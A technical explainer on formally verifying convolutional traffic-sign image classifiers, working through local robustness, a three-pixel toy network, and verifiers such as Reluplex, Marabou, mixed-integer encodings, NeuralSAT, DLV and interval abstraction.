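# Formal verification of convolutional image classifiers for vehicles under occlusion and image perturbation

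## What a robustness proof for an image classifier says

Formal verification means proving mathematically, rather than by testing, that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Engineers have long done this for processor designs and some conventional software, but the practice is new for neural networks. VNN-COMP, the field's annual tool competition, began in 2020, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) still call the problem open in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

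Verification of an image classifier usually aims to prove local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same label to a photograph and to every altered copy of it within a set specified in advance. The alterations might be slight sensor noise, a strip of tape across a road sign, or the dimmer light of dusk. Cars encounter all of these, so they are an obvious application.

### From the camera to the label

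The classifier is a middle step in the recognition process. First, a detector searches the camera frame and draws a box around anything that looks like a sign. The software then cuts out that box, rescales it to a fixed size and runs the classifier on it, which yields a label such as "speed limit 70". *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) also divides sign recognition into isolating the sign and then naming it. NVIDIA's driving software does the same, according to Rodriguez Hervas in *Classifying Traffic Signs and Traffic Lights with SignNet and LightNet DNNs*. One network finds signs and a separate convolutional network determines their type, so that engineers can tune detection without affecting classification.

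Driving software processes a classifier's label further before planning the car's movement. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, which documents version 2.0 of Baidu's open-source driving system, describes a traffic-light classifier with four outputs (black, red, yellow, green). The system accepts the most likely colour only if its probability is high enough. Another module then compares the result with recent history and resets the label to red if yellow appears straight after red. Autoware, another open-source system, also classifies a cropped image around each light, and changes the label to "unknown" when the crop looks backlit. A single wrong label may therefore not reach the planning software, and a correct one may arrive too late or not at all.

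Production cars use the same kind of function. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence of camera-based sign recognition in cars from at least 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. European Union law now encourages its use, because since July 2024 a new vehicle cannot be registered without intelligent speed assistance (Noerr, *Advanced vehicle systems*, a law firm's briefing). Under the technical rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), the system must determine the speed limit and use it either to warn the driver or to limit the vehicle's speed automatically. In a road test, it must determine the limit correctly for at least 90% of the distance driven.

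Those rules require sign recognition only when no part of the sign is covered, the camera has a clear view of it for at least one second, and there is no fog, heavy rain or snow. A speed limit sign half hidden by leaves is therefore exempt. Manufacturers may exceed this minimum, but the regulation itself provides no assurance about occluded signs.

### The German sign dataset

Researchers who verify sign classifiers mostly use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), as do the examples below. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built it from about ten hours of daytime driving video and describe it in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). It contains 51,840 cropped images in 43 classes, and 12,630 of the images form the test set. Each physical sign appears in 30 images taken as the car approached, so it is small and coarse in the first images and large and possibly blurred in the last.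 The crops range from 15×15 to 222×193 pixels.

In the 2011 competition on this data, a committee of convolutional networks already classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, against 98.84% for the average human participant and 99.22% for the best one. Stallkamp and colleagues found that a single physical sign, a yellow diamond that marks right of way, accounted for more than 15% of the committee's roughly 68 mistakes. The committee failed on the frames in which overexposure had washed out the sign's yellow centre. It also failed on a few signs with reflections or graffiti on them. Test accuracy is an average over the photographs that happened to be taken, and it gives no information about how the network would classify one of them if the sun had been slightly lower.

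### The network as a formula

To prove anything about a network one needs it as mathematics. An image is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel and colour channel, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network alternates two operations. The first is an affine map, which multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants. The second applies an activation function to each resulting number separately, in most verified networks the ReLU, max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. With three layers the whole function is

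F(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where the matrices W and the constants b come from training and no longer change. F(x) is a list of scores, one per class (43 for GTSRB), and the label is the class with the highest score. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, a verifier for occluded images, use this formula for any number of layers.

Convolution fits the same formula. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Take a row of three pixels, x1, x2 and x3, and the filter (1, −1). The filter fits in two positions and produces two numbers:

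z1 = x1 − x2
z2 = x2 − x3

As a matrix acting on the three pixels, this convolution has the rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). The zeros appear because each output depends on only a few neighbouring pixels, and the two rows contain the same weights, shifted by one place. A convolution differs from a general affine map only in this sparsity and weight sharing.

The winning networks of 2011 took a 48×48 colour crop, and their first layer used 7×7 filters to produce 100 maps of 42×42 values. That convolution needs 14,700 weights if every filter reads all three colour channels, whereas an unrestricted matrix between the same input and output would need about 1.2 billion. A verifier that handles affine layers and ReLUs can also handle pooling. Average pooling is affine, and max pooling can be rewritten using max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

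Guo and colleagues consider only fully connected networks, in which every output of a layer may depend on every input. A convolutional layer is a special case with most weights at zero, so their definitions apply to it unchanged, but their running times may not. Postovan and Erașcu argue that a sign classifier needs convolutional layers to be reasonably accurate, and that the resulting increase in parameters kept traffic signs out of the verification benchmarks they surveyed.

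The three-pixel row becomes a complete, if absurdly small, classifier with two more steps. Let h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2), and let the score of the first class exceed that of the second by

margin = 0.25 − h1 − h2.

The two hidden values, h1 and h2, measure how much the brightness drops from left to right. The network outputs one label, say "plain surface", when the drops add up to less than 0.25, and another, say "edge", when they add up to more. All three pixels in the original image are 0.5, so h1 and h2 are both zero, the margin is 0.25 and the label is "plain surface".

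### Local robustness

The *perturbation set* of an image x₀ is the set of altered versions over which somebody wants a property proved. Write it as Ω. A network is *locally robust* at x₀ with respect to Ω if it gives every image in Ω the label that it gives x₀:

for all x in Ω: argmaxⱼ Fⱼ(x) = argmaxⱼ Fⱼ(x₀)

where argmaxⱼ picks the class j with the highest score. This is the definition that Guo and colleagues use, and it puts no restriction on the shape of Ω. In most published work Ω is a *pixel box*, in which every pixel may change independently of the others by at most some amount ε. Mathematicians write it as an ℓ∞ ball, {x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε}, because the ℓ∞ norm of a difference is its largest single entry.

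If c is the label of x₀, the *margin* at x is the score of c minus the highest score among the other classes, F_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of Fⱼ(x). The label stays the same while the margin is positive, so local robustness means that the smallest margin in Ω is above zero. For a GTSRB network, c must score higher than each of the 42 other classes at every point in Ω.

There are too many possible images to test each one. Suppose the camera stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and each value may stay the same or shift by one in either direction. A 48×48 colour crop has 6,912 values. If none of them is 0 or 255, each has three options, so the crop has 3 to the power 6,912 variants, which almost no one could tell apart by eye.

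With three pixels, we can do the proof by hand. If ε is 0.1, each pixel ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and z1 and z2 each range from −0.2 to 0.2. Both ReLUs are *unstable*, meaning their inputs can be positive or negative within the set. A proof has to consider both possibilities for each ReLU, which gives four cases.

| Case | h1 + h2 | Largest possible value | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
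| z1 > 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 − x2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 > 0 | x2 − x3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| z1 > 0, z2 > 0 | x1 − x3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

In the last row, both ReLUs are active, so the sum is (x1 − x2) + (x2 − x3) and the middle pixel cancels. No two pixels can differ by more than 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the margin never falls below 0.05. The image (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) has a margin of 0.05, so this is the exact worst margin, and the network is locally robust on this box. For a general ε, the same argument gives a worst margin of 0.25 − 2ε, so the guarantee holds for every ε below 0.125 and fails at 0.125 and above.

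A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute robustness for networks too large to check by hand. Kaulen and colleagues describe each VNN-COMP task as a network, a property and a time limit. The property file describes a counterexample, which is an image in the perturbation set to which the network gives a different label. The verifier proves robustness by showing that no input fits this description, and refutes it by finding one that does. It may also return "unknown" or run out of time.

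A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Some tools achieve both by splitting the problem into cases, as the table does, or by passing the constraints to a satisfiability solver. Others compute with a simpler, larger set that contains every possible output of a layer, which is fast and sound but may end in "unknown". *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the difficulty of complete methods to exponentially growing running times, and that of incomplete methods to the precision they lose in deep networks.

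Soundness is the essential property of the two, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, as the organisers did. A false claim of robustness is harder to catch, because it comes to light only if someone else finds an image that disproves it.

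### Why a failed attack is not a proof

Most robustness testing looks for a counterexample instead of a proof. The tester searches by random trial or by following the gradient of the margin downward, and reports how often the search succeeds. One counterexample is enough to disprove robustness. Guo and colleagues, for example, show a 70 km/h sign that a network classifies as 30 km/h when a 5×5 patch of altered pixels is placed on it, so the network is not robust to such patches on that image. A failed search doesn't prove robustness, because the search may have missed a counterexample.

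In the three-pixel network, for example, raising ε to 0.13, slightly past the threshold, gives a worst margin of −0.01, and (0.63, 0.5, 0.37) is a counterexample. Only about one image in 460 in the box changes the label, so a tester who draws 100 images at random finds no counterexample about 80% of the time. An attack that follows the slope usually works much better, but here it also fails if it starts at the original image. The inputs to both ReLUs are exactly zero there, and common software takes the slope at zero to be zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Starting from a random point would usually fix this, but a tester whose attack has failed can't tell whether a different starting point was needed.

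Tests on commercial vehicles also show that failed attacks do not prove robustness. Wang and colleagues put adversarial stickers, designed on publicly available models, on stop signs and speed limit signs and drove four commercial vehicle models past them. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source model and vehicle, 28 had no effect. A tester who had tried only those 28 would have concluded that the cars withstand the attack, although such stickers can work every time against certain functions. Wang and colleagues think many of the attacks failed because the cars appear to remember a sign, once detected, until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. This memory may well make the car safer, but it is not evidence that the network's label stays the same under small changes to the image.

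Unlike testing, the proof in the table above covers all of the infinitely many images in the box with ε = 0.1, including those no tester would think to try.

### What a correct proof leaves out

Local robustness compares the network's answers with each other, not with what the sign really is. If the network misreads the overexposed right-of-way sign and every image in the box around it in the same way, it is locally robust there, and a verifier can correctly prove this even though every answer is wrong. Some researchers build the true class into the property instead. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses the image's given label in place of the network's own answer, so a misclassified image fails at once. The true class also counts in *verified accuracy*, a common summary figure that gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly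 and for which the verifier proves robustness. Both approaches depend on the dataset being labelled correctly.

The proof also doesn't cover images outside the set. If the right-hand pixel of the example is blackened, so that the row reads (0.5, 0.5, 0), h2 becomes 0.5, the margin becomes −0.25 and the label changes. The proof for ε = 0.1 is still valid, because it doesn't cover a pixel change of 0.5. Enlarging the box to include such images would soon require the network to give the same label to images that should have different ones. With ε = 0.5 the box contains every possible three-pixel image, including those with real edges, so only a network that always gives the same answer could pass. A useful perturbation set has to include changes that preserve the sign's meaning and exclude those that alter it, and a pixel box separates the two only crudely.

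Each proof also covers only one image and its perturbation set. GTSRB has 30 photographs of every physical sign, and a proof for one photograph does not extend to the next unless the next lies in that set, which it will not when the frames are taken metres apart. The proof does not extend to a badly placed crop either. Two of the committee's errors in 2011 came from inaccurate annotations that left the sign off-centre, and a detector in a moving car can make the same mistake. A verified accuracy of, say, 80% would describe only the 12,630 test photographs, some with proofs and some without. Every frame the car captures is new, so applying that figure to the next sign it meets is an ordinary statistical inference, which depends on how closely the test images resemble what the car sees on the road.

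## Deciding a query exactly with satisfiability solvers

The hand proof for the three-pixel network covered all four combinations of ReLU states. A network with 300 unstable ReLUs would have 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number. Exact verifiers are designed to give the same certainty while checking only a small fraction of the cases, and most start by turning robustness into a satisfiability problem.

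### Robustness as a search for a counterexample

A satisfiability solver takes a list of constraints and either finds values that meet all of them or reports that no such values exist. To verify robustness, one lists everything that would have to be true of a counterexample. For the three-pixel network with ε = 0.1, the list is:

0.4 ≤ x1, x2, x3 ≤ 0.6

z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x3

h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)

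0.25 − h1 − h2 ≤ 0

The first line is the perturbation set, the next two are the network's equations, and the last requires a margin of zero or less. If the solver finds a solution, its x values are the pixels of a counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", every image in the set has a positive margin, which proves robustness. With the 43 classes of GTSRB, the last line instead requires that at least one of the 42 other classes score at least as high as the original. One can split this into 42 queries, and the network is robust if all are unsatisfiable.

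The ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the query, and solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) can handle them in principle. These solvers combine a SAT engine, which handles true-or-false choices, with a second solver for the arithmetic, in an architecture known as DPLL(T). The engineer writes each ReLU as an either-or statement (either z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or z ≥ 0 and h = z). The SAT engine picks one side of each statement, and the arithmetic solver checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that this method scales poorly to large networks because the SAT engine may try every combination of sides, with a separate arithmetic problem for each.

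### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts off the either-or choices for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and a table of equations that expresses some variables in terms of the others. The equations always hold, but a value may temporarily lie outside its allowed range. At each step the algorithm moves an out-of-range variable back into range, first rearranging an equation if that variable depends on others. If a variable is out of range and none of the variables it depends on can move in the direction that would help, the constraints have no solution.

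Reluplex allows a second kind of temporary error. It stores the input z and the output h of each ReLU as separate variables, and h need not equal max(z, 0) at first. Once every variable is within its range, the algorithm looks for a ReLU where h differs from max(z, 0) and changes z or h to correct it. If this pushes another variable out of range, the simplex steps resume.

For example, the three-pixel network has a counterexample at ε = 0.13, where each pixel may range from 0.37 to 0.63. Katz and colleagues start with all variables at zero, but the run is shorter if it starts from the original image, with every pixel at 0.5 and both hidden values at 0.

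1. The sum h1 + h2 is 0 and has to be at least 0.25, so the algorithm raises h1 to 0.25.
2. The first ReLU is now wrong, because z1 is still 0. Raising z1 to 0.25 repairs it but drives x1 up to 0.75.
3. That is above 0.63. The algorithm brings x1 down to 0.63 and lowers x2 to 0.38, which keeps z1 at 0.25.
4. This makes z2 equal to −0.12, which agrees with h2 = 0. Nothing is left to repair.

The solution is the image (0.63, 0.38, 0.5). Its margin is exactly zero, and a tie counts as a failure in this query. Lowering x2 by another 0.01 makes the margin negative and changes the label. The algorithm found this solution without having to fix any ReLU as active or inactive.

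With ε = 0.1, the same steps do not reach a solution. The first pixel can rise only to 0.6, so the second would have to drop to 0.35, below its limit of 0.4. Putting it back at 0.4 reduces z1 to 0.2, which violates the first ReLU again. Shifting the missing 0.05 to h2 violates the second ReLU. Since no solution exists, repairs alone could go on forever, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits the query in two when the count reaches five, a limit Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. One half of the query adds z1 ≤ 0 and the other adds z1 ≥ 0, which makes the first ReLU linear in both.

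Splitting on z1, and then on z2 where necessary, produces a tree with three leaves.

| Leaf | h1 + h2 | Why it cannot exceed 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | h2 | z2 is at most 0.6 − 0.4, so h2 is too |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 − x2 | the largest difference between two pixels is 0.2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x3 | the middle pixel cancels, leaving one such difference |

A counterexample needs h1 + h2 to be at least 0.25, so all three leaves are unsatisfiable and the network is robust. The first leaf covers two of the hand proof's cases, because once h1 is zero the state of the second ReLU no longer matters. In the third leaf, the verifier needs the equations as well as the range of each variable, because the ranges alone let h1 and h2 each reach 0.2, which would allow a sum of 0.4.

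On larger networks, Reluplex avoids splits mostly by tightening the ranges of variables. Every split narrows the possible values of other variables, and a ReLU whose input can no longer change sign doesn't need to be split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, none of the rest needed a split. When a contradiction appears, Reluplex also identifies the earlier split that caused it and can undo several splits at once.

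Reluplex was tested on 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the possible combinations of ReLU states.

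They also checked local robustness at five input points of one network, using the same box-shaped perturbation set as for images. At one of these points, the proof took 6 seconds for a box of size 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a box of size 0.1. A larger box generally leaves more ReLUs unstable. An image classifier also poses the problem of input size, since a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, while each input to these networks has five.

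### Why no solver is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that a claimed solution is quick to check, here by running the network on the image, but that a method able to find solutions quickly in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The proof translates any problem of a standard hard type, 3-SAT, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each stating that at least one of three true-or-false conditions holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with conditions q1, q2 and q3:

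y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

The result is 1 if any condition is true and 0 otherwise. The negation of x is 1 − x, which is linear. Requiring the results for all n clauses to sum to n gives a query that has a solution exactly when the original problem does.

The network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction also has to rule out values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues compute ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) for a small δ and require the result to lie between 0 and δ. As printed, this condition doesn't rule out those values, because every x from 0 to 1 meets it. Requiring the sum to equal δ fixes this, because within that range the sum equals δ only at x = 0 and x = 1.

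The theorem is about the worst case, so no exact verifier can be expected to run quickly on every network. A trained sign classifier may still be easier to verify than a network built to encode a logic puzzle, and the ACAS Xu results suggest that real networks can be much easier.

### Marabou

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a reimplementation of the same procedure. OccRob, the occlusion verifier of Guo and colleagues, builds on Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how much the solver has changed since it began. Before any search, Marabou repeatedly tightens the range of every variable and removes the ReLUs that are stable. Each time a split then creates a new subproblem, it recomputes the ranges layer by layer, using one of the approximate methods that other verifiers use on their own.

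Marabou now uses a newer procedure, DeepSoI, by default instead of Reluplex's one-at-a-time repairs. DeepSoI sums the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero. For one ReLU, with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z already enforced, the violation is the smaller of h and h − z, which is zero exactly when h = max(z, 0). The search is partly random and provably converges to a solution if one exists. If the total stays above zero, Marabou splits on the ReLU that seems to affect it most. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the old procedure in experiments. They also found a way to split by changing only a variable's range, without adding equations, which cut the simplex component's running time by more than half.

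Marabou can also produce a certificate for an "unsatisfiable" answer, which lets a separate program check the result. This addresses a weakness of Reluplex, which uses floating-point numbers for speed and so introduces rounding errors. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and reset the table of equations when it exceeded one millionth, but acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee soundness. For the third leaf of the example, the certificate would list the constraints to add up: h1 + h2 = x1 − x3, x1 ≤ 0.6, x3 ≥ 0.4 and h1 + h2 ≥ 0.25. Together they give 0.25 ≤ 0.2, a contradiction. The complete certificate contains the tree of splits and a sum of this kind for every leaf. In 2024, certificate production didn't yet work with some of Marabou's features, such as parallel solving, and a formally verified checker was still under development.

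### The mixed-integer encoding

Another way to make the either-or choice is to give it a number. Mixed-integer programming deals with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and engineers have used commercial solvers for it, such as Gurobi, on scheduling and logistics problems for years. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) adds a variable a, which may be only 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

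h ≥ z

h ≥ 0

h ≤ u · a

h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

If a is 0, the second and third lines force h to be 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0. If a is 1, the first and last lines force h to equal z, and the second then requires z ≥ 0. The remaining upper limit on h has no effect in either case, because z always lies between l and u. In the three-pixel network with ε = 0.1, both ReLUs have l = −0.2 and u = 0.2. Only unstable ReLUs need the extra variable. *SART* (2026) notes that a ReLU that is always active copies its input, and one that is always inactive outputs zero.

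A mixed-integer solver first drops the requirement that a be a whole number and lets it take any value between 0 and 1. The problem is then linear and easy to solve, but the answer is only an upper bound. For h1 + h2 the bound is 0.3, which is too high for a proof, so the solver fixes a at 0 and at 1 in turn and solves each case. If it starts with the first ReLU, it reaches the same three leaves as before. It can also minimise the margin instead of just testing its sign, which gives the exact worst value, 0.05.

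How well this works depends on l and u. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares the encoding with an older one that replaces both with a single number M, the larger of −l and u, which makes the limit on one side slightly looser. Choosing an M that is far too large can make the limits much looser. If M is 1,000 in the three-pixel network, setting a to 0.5 lets h1 rise to about 500, so the first, easy step yields no useful information.

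Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi and four general SMT solvers on eight ACAS Xu queries with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, Gurobi solved three, and none of the SMT solvers solved more than two. But the Gurobi encoding used a "very large" M, which probably put it at a disadvantage, and all eight queries had solutions, so the comparison tested finding counterexamples rather than proving robustness. Wu and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, and Marabou has an optional mode that tightens the ranges first and then passes the whole query to Gurobi.

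### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

SAT solvers owe much of their speed to clause learning. When a combination of choices fails, the solver records the reason as a new constraint, called a clause, and never tries that combination again. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) applies clause learning to neural networks in a verifier called NeuralSAT, which gives each ReLU a variable that is true when the ReLU is active and false otherwise. NeuralSAT then runs a loop that *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes in detail. It sets one variable, derives any others that follow from the recorded clauses, and uses linear programming and approximate bounds to check whether a counterexample with these ReLU states is still possible. If not, it analyses the conflict, adds a clause and backtracks. The loop ends when no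 combination remains, which proves the property, or when a complete assignment passes the check, which gives a counterexample.

On the three-pixel network, NeuralSAT might begin by making r1 false. Then h1 is zero and h2 is at most 0.2, so no counterexample is possible, and the recorded clause is "r1 is true". Next it tries making r2 false, which also rules out a counterexample. Since h1 alone can't reach 0.25 in either state of the first ReLU, the clause doesn't need to mention r1 and can be "r2 is true". Both variables must now be true, but that combination allows no counterexample either, so the property is proved.

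Clauses save little work in this example, but they can save more in a large network. Suppose the solver finds that ReLUs 17 and 230 can't both be active while ReLU 5 is inactive. The clause "17 inactive, or 230 inactive, or 5 active" then rules out that combination in every branch not yet explored, including branches that differ in hundreds of other ReLUs. Clauses that contain fewer ReLUs rule out more of the search.

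### Searching over discrete images

DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a tool published at about the same time as Reluplex, uses the fact that camera images have whole-number colour values to search a finite set of perturbations instead of a continuous one. The user chooses a region around the image and a set of manipulations, each of which changes some of the values by a fixed step. DLV applies the manipulations one after another until the image leaves the region, checking whether the label changes along the way. It then moves on to the values inside the network, one layer at a time, using the SMT solver Z3 to compute a region and steps for each layer that match those of the layer before.

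The guarantee holds only if the steps are so small that the label can't change between two neighbouring points with the same label. At the input, steps of a single brightness level meet this condition because no digital image lies in between, but the number of such images is astronomical. DLV therefore takes larger steps, changes only some of the values, and treats different features of the image as independent. Its developers concede that they can't confirm that the condition holds for real networks. In their demonstration on a network that classifies points in a plane, a grid of nine points missed a change of label inside the region, and the search found it only at the next layer. Katz and colleagues objected that a "safe" verdict from such a search holds only if the finite set of points represents the infinite region.

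DLV's counterexamples don't depend on that assumption. On GTSRB images scaled to 32×32 pixels, DLV took about 20 minutes to alter a stop sign so that the network classified it as a 30 speed limit with a confidence of 0.79. It took seconds to alter an 80 limit so that the network classified it as a 30 limit with a confidence of 0.99. DLV also produced a "go right" sign that the network classified as "go straight". By contrast, DLV's safety result for a street-sign photograph on a much larger network covered changes to 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the second layer, or 0.6% of them.

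### Binarised networks

One can also make the network itself discrete. In a binarised network, the weights and the outputs of hidden neurons are all either +1 or −1, so the verification query can be written as a purely Boolean formula that an ordinary SAT solver can handle. Postovan and Erașcu's traffic sign classifiers are binarised networks.

A neuron in such a network multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and outputs +1 if the sum reaches a threshold. Each product is +1 if the input and the weight agree and −1 if they differ, so the sum depends only on the number of agreements. For example, a neuron with three inputs, the weights +1, −1 and +1, and a threshold of zero outputs +1 when at least two of these statements are true: the first input is +1, the second is −1, the third is +1. If p1, p2 and p3 stand for these statements and y means that the output is +1, six clauses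 describe the neuron completely. For each pair of statements, one clause requires that if y is true, at least one of the pair is true, and another requires that if both are true, so is y.

For longer sums it would take far too many clauses to list every subset, so the encoding builds a running count instead. Let s(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i statements are true. Then

s(i, j) is true exactly when s(i − 1, j) is true, or when both s(i − 1, j − 1) and pᵢ are true.

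This needs up to one extra variable for each pair (i, j). A 3×3 filter that reads 64 channels has 576 inputs. If the threshold is about half that number, the count takes up to 166,000 variables for one neuron at one position. More compact encodings exist, but the formula for a whole network is still large. Pixels aren't binary, so each eight-bit brightness value becomes eight Boolean variables, and the first layer has to add whole numbers.

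In return, the arithmetic inside the network is exact, so rounding can't invalidate a proof, and max pooling becomes a logical "or". The worst case is no better than for ReLU networks, since satisfiability of Boolean formulas is NP-complete. A proof for a binarised network doesn't carry over to the ordinary network it may have replaced, because the two compute different functions.

### Why convolutional layers are hard

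A convolutional layer with 16 filters, applied at every position of a 32×32 image, produces 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 values, each with its own ReLU. That is 55 times as many ReLUs as in an entire ACAS Xu network, and a sign classifier has several such layers.

Weight sharing reduces the storage these layers need, but not the number of cases. The same filter is applied to different pixels at each position, so its ReLU may be active at one position and inactive at the next. The three-pixel network has one filter with two distinct weights, yet the proof still had to split on both of its ReLUs. The number of cases depends on how many ReLUs are unstable, which may be a minority for a small ε. But if only 5% of the 16,384 were unstable, about 820 would remain in the first layer alone.

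The sparse connections may also make each split less useful. In a fully connected network, fixing one ReLU can narrow the range of every neuron in the next layer. If the next layer is a convolution with 3×3 filters, fixing one ReLU directly affects only nine neighboring positions in each map, so the verifier may need many more splits to fix the ReLUs in distant parts of the image. Larger perturbation sets make this worse, for the same reason as with ACAS Xu.

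### Reusing conflicts and choosing better splits

Marabou and the faster verifiers that run on graphics processors both use branch and bound, which splits a query into cases and bounds each one. Two papers from 2026 try to make each split more effective.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues reuse recorded conflicts from one query in the next in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). This is sound when the second query is stricter than the first. If its perturbation set is smaller, for example, a combination of ReLU states that allows no counterexample in the larger set allows none in the smaller one. In the three-pixel network with ε = 0.12, the first ReLU can't be inactive in a counterexample, because h2 alone reaches at most 0.24. This conflict also holds for ε = 0.1, but not for ε = 0.13, where h2 can reach 0.26.

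Such sequences of queries arise in a binary search for the largest ε at which an image is robust. On a fully connected network for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, reuse in Marabou reduced the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35. The search finished in time for 185 of 1,000 images, up from 160, so neither version found the answer for most images. Elsaleh and colleagues report their largest speedup, 1.92, on a spacecraft docking problem that doesn't involve images.

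They also tested a convolutional network for GTSRB, but here they looked for pixels that are enough to fix the label whatever values the other pixels take. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that could be reused. For those 70, the average number of features in the explanation fell from 848.5 to 844.2, but reuse shortened the explanations sooner once the search had run for about 20 seconds.

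*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts more effort into choosing which ReLU to split. For each ReLU on a short list of candidates, the verifier simulates the split and a further one below it, and measures how much they would help. Marabou's version counts the ReLUs that become stable. If a split stabilises m ReLUs in one branch and n in the other, its score is mn/(m + n + 1). This favours balanced splits, so nine and one score 0.8, while five and five score 2.3. The simulation can also stabilise a ReLU outright, because if its input is positive in both branches, it is positive without the split. Lookahead takes time, so the verifier uses it only for the first few levels of the tree, where a bad choice wastes the most time. On one hard query in Marabou, lookahead cut the time from 538 to 66 seconds, while on an easy one it increased the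 time from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds.

The paper's largest reported gain, 57% more solved queries, comes from one benchmark in which patterns of neuron activity define the input regions. Marabou solved 47 of its 235 queries instead of 30. On four fully connected networks for handwritten digits, the total solved rose from 1,082 to 1,101 of 2,000 with one underlying rule for choosing splits and from 1,073 to 1,083 with another. On two of these networks, the number solved fell slightly under one of the rules.

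Davis and colleagues tested convolutional networks with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors and already simulated one level of splits. On six sets of queries about image classifiers, lookahead lowered the average solving time by 4% to 22%. The number of queries solved rose from 617 to 619 out of 1,072.

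## Bounding the outputs by abstraction

Branch and bound must bound each case quickly, but exact solvers are slow when a convolutional network has tens of thousands of ReLUs. Abstract interpretation, a technique from the analysis of ordinary software, replaces the solver with arithmetic on sets. The verifier starts with a simple shape that encloses the perturbation set, such as the pixel box itself. For each layer in turn, it computes a new shape that encloses every output the layer can produce from the previous shape. The final shape encloses all possible margins. If the smallest margin in it is positive, the network is robust to every perturbation in the set.

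This is sound because no step discards a real output. The hidden values of every image in the perturbation set lie inside each enclosure along the way, so its margin lies inside the last one. (The argument assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding errors can break it.)

Each shape is a relaxation, so it also contains values that no image produces. If the smallest margin is negative, it may come from a counterexample or from one of these extra values. The verifier can't distinguish the two cases, so it returns "unknown". Tighter shapes contain fewer extra values but take longer to compute.

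### Intervals

The simplest enclosure gives every value a lower and an upper limit and treats the values as independent. The verifier carries these ranges through an affine layer by writing each one as a centre c plus or minus a radius r. The new centre is Wc + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

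In the three-pixel network with ε = 0.1, each pixel has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1. Both z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x3 therefore have centre 0 and radius 0.2, and h1 and h2 range from 0 to 0.2. Their sum is at most 0.4, which gives a lower bound of −0.15 on the margin. The true minimum is 0.05, so the classification is robust, but the interval bounds are too loose to prove it.

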